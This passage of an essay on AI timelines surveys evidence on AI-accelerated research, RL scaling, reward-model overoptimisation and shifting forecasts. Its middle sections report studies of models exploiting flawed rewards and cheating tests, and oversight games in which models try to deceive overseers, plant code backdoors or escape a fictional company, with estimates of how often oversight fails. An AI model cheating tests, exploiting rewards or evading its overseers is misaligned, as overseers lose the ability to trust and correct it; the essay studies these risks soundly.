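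A second experiment could let some teams keep unlimited use of AI but give them only half their usual compute for experiments. If their results were nearly as good, AI labour could replace many experiments, and a feedback loop might continue with a fixed supply of chips. If they made only half as many discoveries, faster thinking would be of little use without more hardware. A competitive company would be reluctant to slow down its teams, and a trial of a few months would miss ideas that take years to produce results. But a small trial would cost little compared with a training run, and its result would help the company plan its spending on chips.

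The easiest way to improve the evidence is for Anthropic to publish data it already has. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks of METR's. Anthropic could also release its older figures after a delay, or let a second evaluator examine the private evidence and say whether it reaches the same estimate. Until one of these happens, a forecaster who assumes an acceleration of 2 instead of 1.3 has to rely almost entirely on METR's judgement. If the forecaster thought transformative AI was eight years away at the old pace, assuming the higher figure brings the date about two years closer.

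## How the first transformative systems will be trained

Faster AI research could change how developers train models as well as how soon those models reach a given ability. Even Wentworth conceded that alignment researchers have good reason to care which architecture takes off first.

Developers train today's leading models with a combination of pretraining on human text and RL. They could go back to relying more on pretraining, or expand RL on verifiable tasks until it shapes most of what a model does. They could also adopt a new architecture, or continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it.

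### What each method would mean for alignment work

If the first transformative system gets nearly all its ability from predicting human text, and light training afterwards only teaches it to follow instructions, its concepts would come from human writing. Interpretability researchers would then know roughly what to look for, and overseers could learn a lot by reading its chain of thought. Work on choosing the training text would matter more, because the model would learn its bad behavior from that text. Research on how models exploit flawed rewards would be much less useful. A theory of goal-directed agents might also be much less useful, if a model that imitates millions of writers has no stable goal of its own.

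Long RL on verifiable tasks would reverse much of this. The model may have learned to cheat from so much practice at passing tests, so research on cheating, secure test environments and amplified oversight would apply directly. The theorists' work would also become more relevant, if they finished in time. Methods that rely on the model resembling a human writer would be less trustworthy. These include reading its chain of thought, because rewarding only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

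If the architecture changes, interpretability tools built for the transformer could stop working, as Paleka warned, and so could any technique that assumes the model reasons in text. Restricting a model's access and monitoring its actions should still work, because neither depends on how the model computes. Theory that holds for any capable agent should also still apply.

Continual learning would complicate safety testing even if the architecture stayed the same. Developers now test a fixed set of weights before release. If the weights changed daily, a model that passed its tests in March could behave differently by June, and copies serving different customers could diverge. Testing would have to continue for as long as the model was in use.

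These predictions come from looking at what each kind of research relies on, and experiments could overturn any of them.

### Will developers keep the present approach?

Developers have the chips, software and staff for the current approach, and it still works. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, a rival method would have to go from first idea to the largest training runs in about three years. This is possible, since the transformer went from publication in 2017 to GPT-3 in 2020, but most new ideas never reach that scale.

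Pretraining and RL also support each other. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model's pretraining loss predicts its score after a large amount of RL more closely than it predicts its score before RL. A company that wants more from RL therefore has a reason to improve its pretraining.

The boundary between the stages may also blur. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares further training in separate stages with a unified method, using models that share the same pretraining. The unified method gave higher accuracy at small and large budgets, while staged training was competitive at medium budgets on problems like those used in training. If developers adopted such a method, RL's share of compute would be harder to define.

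One argument against continuity is that another invention on the scale of the transformer, to which Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 352-fold saving in compute, would give every laboratory a reason to switch methods. AI systems that do research might find one sooner than people would.

The present approach could also run out of easy improvements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI scaled up pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it quietly retired. Whether RL can keep making up for weaker gains from pretraining depends on how much additional RL improves the models.

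### How much of the training is RL

RL's share of training compute is the most direct sign of a change in method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The paper also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

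Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* cites a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggested that RL had used as much compute as pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, spent more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. That report is a second-hand account from a marketing blog. A company building a specialised coding model also has more reason to rely on RL than one building a general model.

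These figures describe four companies with different aims, so they don't show a trend. RL's share also depends on whether one counts operations or chip time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers use 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL. At the middle of each range, an RL operation takes twice as much chip time as a pretraining operation. If Grok 4 used equal numbers of operations for the two stages, RL would have taken about two thirds of the chip time.

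Even an accurate total doesn't show how a developer used the compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides it into compute for making attempts, updating the weights and grading the results. He points out that a larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer attempts or updates. Two laboratories could report the same total even though one had updated its model far more often. The total therefore doesn't show how far RL moved the model from its starting point, which an alignment researcher would want to know.

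The industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came entirely from training after pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI was still spending less on reinforcement learning (RL) than on pretraining. If both are right, RL was driving progress while using less compute than pretraining.

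RL's share may not keep rising, either. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to work out how best to divide a compute budget among training stages. In the model, pretraining gets the largest share, while RL's share rises at first as the budget grows, then falls. Real training runs are far more complicated, but the result is a reason not to extrapolate RL's recent growth in a straight line.

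### Predicting what more RL will buy

Scaling laws for pretraining describe a loss that falls towards a floor. Khatri and colleagues wanted an equivalent for RL, where the usual measure is the share of problems a model solves. They used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, and R is the share of problems the model solves at that point. R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. B sets how steep the curve is.

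In a hypothetical example, a model starts at 25% and has a ceiling of 65%. C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, and B is 1.7, close to the value in the largest experiment.

| GPU-hours of RL | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 45% |
| 20,000 | 56% |
| 40,000 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 64% |

The first 20,000 hours add 31 points, and the last 60,000 add fewer than three.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program can check. They combined the best techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. For the main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the unstable beginning, and then continued the run to 100,000. The curve gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of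 100% when fitted to the same data.

The method also worked on a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, where a curve fitted to 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000. However, both tests used the early part of a run to predict the rest of the same run. This helps an engineer decide whether to keep going, but it is much less useful for forecasting the results of a future model trained with an untried recipe.

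The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts also raised it, although progress was slower at first. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of its RL compute. Because the ceiling changed this much within one study, the ceiling for a single setup can't be taken as the limit of RL.

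Short runs may not reveal a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that the S-shaped curve flattens only after very long training, so its ceiling can't be estimated reliably from the early part.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, without limit. Both formulas fitted the early training of two models almost equally well, so the early data didn't show which would better predict each model's later progress. When the team trained the models to nearly twice that compute, one stayed closer to the formula without a limit, while the other levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

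The longest successful extrapolation comes from outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used small experiments in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, to accurately predict performance with up to 100 times the compute. The predictions worked better for Elo scores, which rate players relative to one another, than for average game scores. Games provide unlimited practice and exact scores, so they are close to a best case for this kind of prediction.

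### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

Ord thinks RL gives a poor return on compute. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, OpenAI would need 10,000 times as much RL compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

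Ord suggests this is because a model gets a correction after every token in pretraining, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

Scaling up RL added little to the total cost of training while developers used little of it. In Ord's illustration, increasing RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large, and each further tenfold increase raises it almost tenfold. He estimates that a gain equal to that between successive GPT generations would take a million times as much RL compute, which he considers infeasible.

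Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for these slopes is thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts and Ord had few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as an older method's, though the experiments used much less compute than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of the budget.

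Ord's conclusion depends heavily on the slope. He gets a factor of a million by assuming that, for the same gain, RL compute must grow by twice as many powers of ten as the compute used for answering. If RL's slope were twice as steep, the factor would fall to 1,000. That would still be expensive, but companies could spread the increase over several years of growth in compute and efficiency.

Ord wrote in October 2025 that cheap RL scaling was nearly over. METR has since found that time horizons are growing faster, and that Anthropic's pace has probably doubled. This is evidence against a general slowdown, but it doesn't refute Ord, because outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more RL compute. Some may have come from pretraining, which SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has now fixed, or from better tasks and longer answers.

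If Ord is right about the slope, labs will probably use their additional chips for pretraining and inference, or look harder for a new method. If a steeper slope is achievable, they have good reason to make RL runs much longer.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Long RL on verifiable tasks can produce transformative AI only if the skills it teaches also help with work that no program can grade. Models have done worse on METR's judgement tasks than on code, which suggests that this transfer is far from guaranteed.

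Cheng and colleagues tested whether training a model in one subject improves it in others. They trained two models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects, one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training helped with coding but not with everything else. Improvement in the trained subject was therefore a poor guide to performance in other subjects.

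To see what RL had changed, they compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of its attempts, the trained model used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. These strategies may not have been new, because 16 attempts have about a 72% chance of missing a strategy that the original model uses 2% of the time.

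Cheng and colleagues explain their results with the theory that RL mostly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has. Training on one subject would then help with another if both reward the same strategies, and hurt if it suppresses a strategy the other subject needs. The theory also explains why a trained model can do better on its first attempt but solve fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, as happened on several mathematics tests. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, the trained model did better both on the first attempt (9.9%, up from 3.8%) and within 1,024 attempts (51%, up from 34%).

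If RL mainly selects from what pretraining taught, alignment methods designed for models that imitate human text should remain useful even when RL uses much of the compute. The evidence that it does comes from models with 12 and 14 billion parameters and fairly short training. Khatri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which longer RL uncovered strategies beyond the original model's abilities, and laboratories now train for far longer than Cheng's team did. Coding and planning tests also have checkable answers, so transfer to a task like judging a research proposal is still largely unmeasured.

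### When the reward is only a stand-in

If transfer is weak, developers can train on open-ended work directly, using a second model to supply the reward. This "reward model" learns from examples to predict human judgements. Its predictions are imperfect, and the model in training may learn to exploit the mistakes.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this goes wrong. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and used those to train language models. As training went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward, given by the large model, rose and then fell. For RL, the true reward followed this formula:

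R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d, the optimisation distance, measures how far training has moved the language model's outputs from where they began. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α reflects how much true reward the model gains early on, and β reflects how quickly exploiting mistakes reduces that gain.

With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true reward peaks at a distance of about 20 and falls back to its starting value at about 55. A developer watching only the smaller model's score would see steady progress throughout. Larger reward models did better, fairly predictably.

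The experiment is old and used a model in place of the human, but the formula gives alignment researchers something to measure as RL runs get longer. A test program can also be a stand-in. If its tests catch every wrong answer, more training does no harm, but if they miss some, a longer run gives the model more chances to find the gaps.

### Overseeing a stronger model

People could correct a faulty reward if they could reliably judge the model's work, perhaps with help from a weaker model they trust. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees.

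In one study, language models played four games in which one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. The study measured the models' general ability with Elo scores from a public ranking of chatbots. When a game favors neither side, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten times in eleven. The study then estimated how skill on each side of each game grows with general ability.

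They used these curves to calculate how well nested oversight would work. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
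| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In three of the games, greater ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. Backdoor Code was the exception because stronger attackers were more likely to write a fault that worked, though they were no better at hiding their faults.

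Adding intermediate steps helps only if the oversight game favours the overseer. Suppose the overseer has an even chance against a model 400 Elo points stronger. If a middle step is added at 200 points and skill rises equally fast on both sides, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. In a balanced game, the direct attempt succeeds 9% of the time and the two-step version 6%.

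The percentages are unreliable as forecasts because Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave rather than training them to, and acting out an escape is much easier than escaping. Their more useful finding is that oversight success varies with the task and usually falls as the capability gap between overseer and model grows. A training method that improved models in large jumps would therefore make the last trusted model a worse overseer of the next one.

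### Consistent errors and random ones

Oversight also depends on how models fail. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal calls for different safeguards from one that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

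Bias comes from mistakes the model makes consistently, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance comes from differences between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is random.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. This isn't only because harder questions need longer reasoning. The pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate.

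In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest, though the trend for the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a mathematical goal. As the transformers got larger, their consistent errors shrank faster than their random ones.

A model can become more reliable even as the random share of its error rises. If bias and variance each contribute 20 units of error in a small model, while bias contributes 2 and variance 8 in a larger one, the random share rises from 50% to 80%, but random error falls by more than half.

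Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error, as statistical theory predicts. Averaging suits questions with a fixed answer better than it suits agents, whose first attempt may do something irreversible, such as deleting files.

Their result gives little reason to worry less about long RL on flawed tests, as they acknowledge, because they chose tasks whose targets matched what people wanted. If the training objective is wrong, they expect the consistent part of the error to dominate as models become more capable, because a better model will pursue the wrong objective more accurately. The measure could also miss a consistent aim behind varied results. For example, a model that always tries to cheat might look incoherent if it uses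 different tricks with different outcomes.

### Measurements that would tell the methods apart

For transformative systems that arrive in the next few years, the evidence best fits a large pretrained model with a growing amount of RL on top. The evidence is much weaker for systems that arrive after 2035. The most valuable missing measurement is how well RL on verifiable tasks transfers to open-ended work, because it would help show whether such RL can be enough by itself. RL's share of compute would be easier to publish, but laboratories could raise it a long way without producing a model that can judge research.

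The last three measurements in the table reveal less about which method will win than about the problems a method would bring.

| Measurement | If it is high | If it is low | Research it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL's share of training compute | Long RL is becoming the main method | Pretraining still dominates | High: cheating and flawed rewards. Low: training text and human-like concepts |
| Slope and ceiling of RL's scaling curves | Developers will keep lengthening RL runs | They will return to pretraining or seek a new method | High: secure test environments and theories of agents. Low: safeguards that work on any architecture |
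| Transfer from verifiable to open-ended tasks | RL on verifiable tasks may be enough | Developers need reward models or a new method | High: behaviour outside the training tasks. Low: better reward models and amplified oversight |
| Distance at which true reward peaks | Long training on reward models is workable | Developers must stop early or keep to checkable tasks | High: extending human feedback to harder work. Low: detecting when a model exploits its reward |
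| Oversight success at a given capability gap | People can supervise RL on open-ended work | RL will depend on automatic checks | High: amplified oversight. Low: restricted access and smaller jumps between models |
| Random share of errors | Training has left no strong consistent fault on the tasks tested | Training may have taught a wrong objective | High: error correction and protection against accidents. Low: finding and correcting wrong goals |

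## Whether forecasts have narrowed as evidence arrived

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they felt "somewhat more confident". METR published its study of Anthropic less than three months later. Lifland then moved his median date for an AI that could replace human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. That revision could mean that the evidence is starting to settle the question, or that the August forecast was unreliable from the start.

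### Width, spread and revisions

Forecasts can become clearer in at least three ways. A forecaster's own distribution can narrow, the medians of different forecasters can move closer together, or each forecaster can start making smaller revisions. People usually report the width of a distribution as an 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability.

Agreement between forecasters, narrow individual intervals and stable forecasts don't always occur together. Ten people who read the same METR chart might all give a median of 2031, each with an interval 30 years wide. A forecaster who gives an interval of only three years but shifts it by five years at each annual update isn't much help to a planner.

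A forecast's range in years also shrinks as the median gets closer, even if nobody has learned to forecast better. Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval always runs from a quarter of the median wait to four times that wait, so the uncertainty stays constant in proportion to the wait. With a median 40 years away, the interval runs from 10 to 160 years, and a ten-year project has a 90% chance of finishing in time. With a median four years away, the interval runs from one to 16 years, and the project's chance falls to about 20%, assuming a lognormal distribution.

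### Why good evidence has to move a forecast

The law of total variance connects narrowing with revision. If T is the arrival date and S is evidence the forecaster hasn't seen yet, then

Var(T) = E[ Var(T | S) ] + Var( E[T | S] )

The left-hand side is the forecaster's variance today. The first term on the right is the variance they expect to have after seeing the evidence, and the second measures how much they expect the evidence to move their mean. The forecaster therefore expects the evidence to reduce their variance by exactly the second term.

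Suppose a study is equally likely to give either of two results. The forecaster's mean would be 2031 after one and 2041 after the other, with a standard deviation of four years in both cases. Before the study, the mean is 2036 and the variance is 16 + 25 = 41, a standard deviation of 6.4 years. Either result moves the mean by five years and reduces the variance to 16. A forecaster who was sure the study would not change their mean could not expect it to narrow their forecast.

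A revision shows that forecasting has failed if the forecaster could have predicted it, not if it is merely large. Today's mean should already equal the average of the means that might follow. A long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly to evidence, while large swings back and forth that never narrow the forecast suggest overreaction.

The law holds only on average, so a surprising result can still leave a forecaster less certain than before. It also requires a finite mean, and a timeline has none if it includes some chance that AI never arrives. Forecasters can avoid this problem by tracking the probability of arrival by a fixed year. Someone who gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2028 and updates consistently has at most a 20% chance of ever raising it to 50%. A higher chance would mean their present figure should be above 10%. As the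 earlier hazard-rate example showed, the median arrival date can also move years later just because AI has not yet arrived.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Early forecasters often compared computers with brains. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors asked instead how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain. In simplified form, for her main group of estimates:

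training compute = compute per second of thought × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra estimated the first factor from the brain. The second is the length of the training task, meaning how long a model has to work before it gets feedback. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every token, but one that learns to run a company might get it only after a year. Nobody knew how long the training tasks for transformative AI would need to be, so Cotra spread her probability over lengths from seconds to years. She also included other anchors, such as the amount of computation in evolution. After projecting spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, she arrived at a median of 2050.

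The forecast date depended heavily on the assumed task length. All else equal, a one-year task needs about three million times as much compute as a ten-second task. That difference delays the date by nearly 14 years if effective compute grows threefold a year, and by five and a half years if it grows 15-fold (fivefold compute times threefold algorithmic progress). Fast growth can therefore narrow a forecast even if nobody has learned anything about what transformative AI requires, and a slowdown would widen it again.

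In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, to 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. One reason was that training on short tasks looked more likely to be enough. She had also come to think that AI able to automate AI research would lead to the other transformative capabilities, which reduced what AI had to be able to do at first. Much of the revision came from judgments about what transformative AI requires, which nobody had measured. Long RL makes task length important again, because a model may now work for hours before it receives a reward.

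### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts a series of milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which arrives at roughly the point where the company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The last milestone relevant here is TED-AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In the model, progress towards the later milestones speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

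The original version used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit this method has "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon takes less additional effective compute than the last, which would make the trend "superexponential".

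A simplified calculation shows how much these two inputs matter. It starts from a 16-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time, and uses months instead of effective compute. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, an illustrative figure.

| Horizon required | Months, if every doubling takes four | Months, if doublings keep getting faster |
|---|---|---|
| One year of work | 28 | 21 |
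| Three years | 34 | 24 |
| Thirty years | 47 | 29 |

The requirement makes a difference of more than a year and a half on the steady trend, but it hardly matters on the accelerating trend, where models reach every finite horizon within 40 months.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 when he assumed a shorter doubling time and cut the required horizon from three years to one. By the calculation above, the shorter required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months. METR can measure the doubling time, but no experiment has yet measured the required horizon.

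In August the project added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It preferred uplift. This method estimates how often uplift minus one doubles, then extends that trend to the uplift an automated coder would provide. For example, if engineers work three times as fast, uplift minus one is two, and three more doublings would raise that to 16, so they would work 17 times as fast. Uplift is closer to research than a benchmark is, but somebody still has to decide what level is enough.

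### The November revision

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's study that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the project's most aggressive forecast, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The update also forecasts SAR by several methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
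| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much R&D work it has automated | late 2027 |
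| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

All the dates fall within about a year and a half, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence. Most use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about its own work. If METR's low figure of 1.3 for the total speed-up is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.24. Under the August model, that would have been far less surprising.

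The February date needs particular caution. To get it, the team discarded every simulated history that didn't match METR's estimate, which would be more than 96% of them even in Kokotajlo's version. The model's makers had considered the remaining histories very unlikely, and they haven't established why the model was wrong. When the team also required the histories to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later, because this meant progress had been accelerating more gradually than in most of the remaining histories.

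Lifland and colleagues don't adopt any single method. They all now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

### Which forecasts moved, and in which direction

Other forecasters use different thresholds, so dates in the next table are comparable only within a row. The survey figures come from Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts. Sarma and colleagues compare the group's 2022 and 2023 results.

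| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 (in 2020) | 2040 (in 2022) |
| AI Impacts survey | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labor | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
| Metaculus | General AI | 2039 (in late 2022) | October 2032 (in July 2026) |
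| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 (in April 2025) | around 2030 (in December 2025) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 (in December 2025) | mid-2028 (in April 2026) |
| Lifland | SAR | about 2030 (before METR's report) | 2027 (in November 2026) |

Cook used the earlier Metaculus date in his spending model. The two Metaculus dates may come from differently worded questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed a standing panel in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's median chance of AGI by 2100 was 80%, so without that assumption its median date would be somewhat later than 2050.

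Most revisions were towards earlier dates. Ord reproduces a chart in which the average predicted wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. Such a large shift in one direction suggests that the forecasters reacted too slowly, though a few big surprises, such as the success of large language models, could have caused most of it. By July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was about six years away, so the predicted wait had stopped shrinking quickly.

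The survey's dates depend on how its questions are framed as well as on evidence about AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, presenting the same definition differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years between surveys. AI Impacts could measure such a change more reliably than the date itself, as long as it asked the question the same way each time.

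Kokotajlo's forecasts moved in both directions. *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, warned that his median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028. After the project updated its model at the end of December 2025, he said he expected AGI "around 2030" because progress had been somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, according to The Independent. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that some news articles exaggerated this change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. By November, the project thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

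A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went through a similar reversal. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. The later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* moved back towards earlier dates after several models in a row exceeded expectations. People who respond to evidence can be expected to revise in both directions, but these revisions also show how much a good or bad year can change a forecast.

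### Whether any interval shrank

Evidence that forecast intervals have narrowed is hard to find. Ord shows a set of leading estimates from 2023 whose 80% intervals are all at least 50 years wide. In the AI Impacts surveys, the combined intervals ran from a few years to centuries. Kokotajlo's interval for TED-AI in early 2026 ran from 2027 to after 2050, and Ord's interval for transformative AI runs from three years to 100.

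The November revision of the AI Futures Project's forecasts put more probability on early dates. Kokotajlo had earlier given TED-AI a 27% chance by 2028, and the project's members now give it 35% to 65% before that year begins. The late end of the forecasts may have moved much less. If Kokotajlo shifted half his probability to before 2028 and kept the rest in its old proportions, he would still give dates after January 2037 roughly a one-in-seven chance, so his 80% interval would be at least nine years wide.

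The spread between forecasters has not clearly shrunk either. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution had moved later and Erdil's earlier, which brought the two closer. Then the METR study led the AI Futures Project to return its forecast to 2027. Ord's median was 2038, and the median among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was 2050. Some of this gap comes from different thresholds, and some may close when people who answered before November are asked again.

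People who have read METR's study still disagree. Thezvi puts SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that others are treating one possibility as the expected outcome. He also thinks many forecasters who revised in November were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. If he's right, those forecasters learned less from METR than the size of their revisions suggests.

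### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check a forecast of transformative AI, so the track record consists of predictions about smaller developments. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in May. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from then on, as the 50% horizon does in METR's latest estimate, it will reach about 17 hours by the end of the year, five times the panel's median. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

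Forecasters who work on AI safety full time have made the same kind of error. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project's August model also underestimated the pace of progress.

Kokotajlo has a longer record. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year description of the following five years. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that Kokotajlo had been right about nearly everything, and listed three exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the US to limit chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the dates.

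Forecasts have also been too early, as Moravec's 2010 date was. Naam found that, at 80% reliability, OpenAI's agents improved on real research tasks far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied, though he still calls many of the forecasters' past predictions "stunningly accurate". The record so far suggests that people underestimate benchmark scores and may overestimate how soon those scores lead to reliable work. Timelines depend on both, so the first error makes them too long and the second makes them too short.

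### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord concludes that almost everyone should have a broad distribution over AI timelines. He first points to disagreement among people who know the subject well. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median forecast for full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord argues that to hold a narrow forecast, you would have to think it very unlikely that someone on the other side sees things more clearly than you do.

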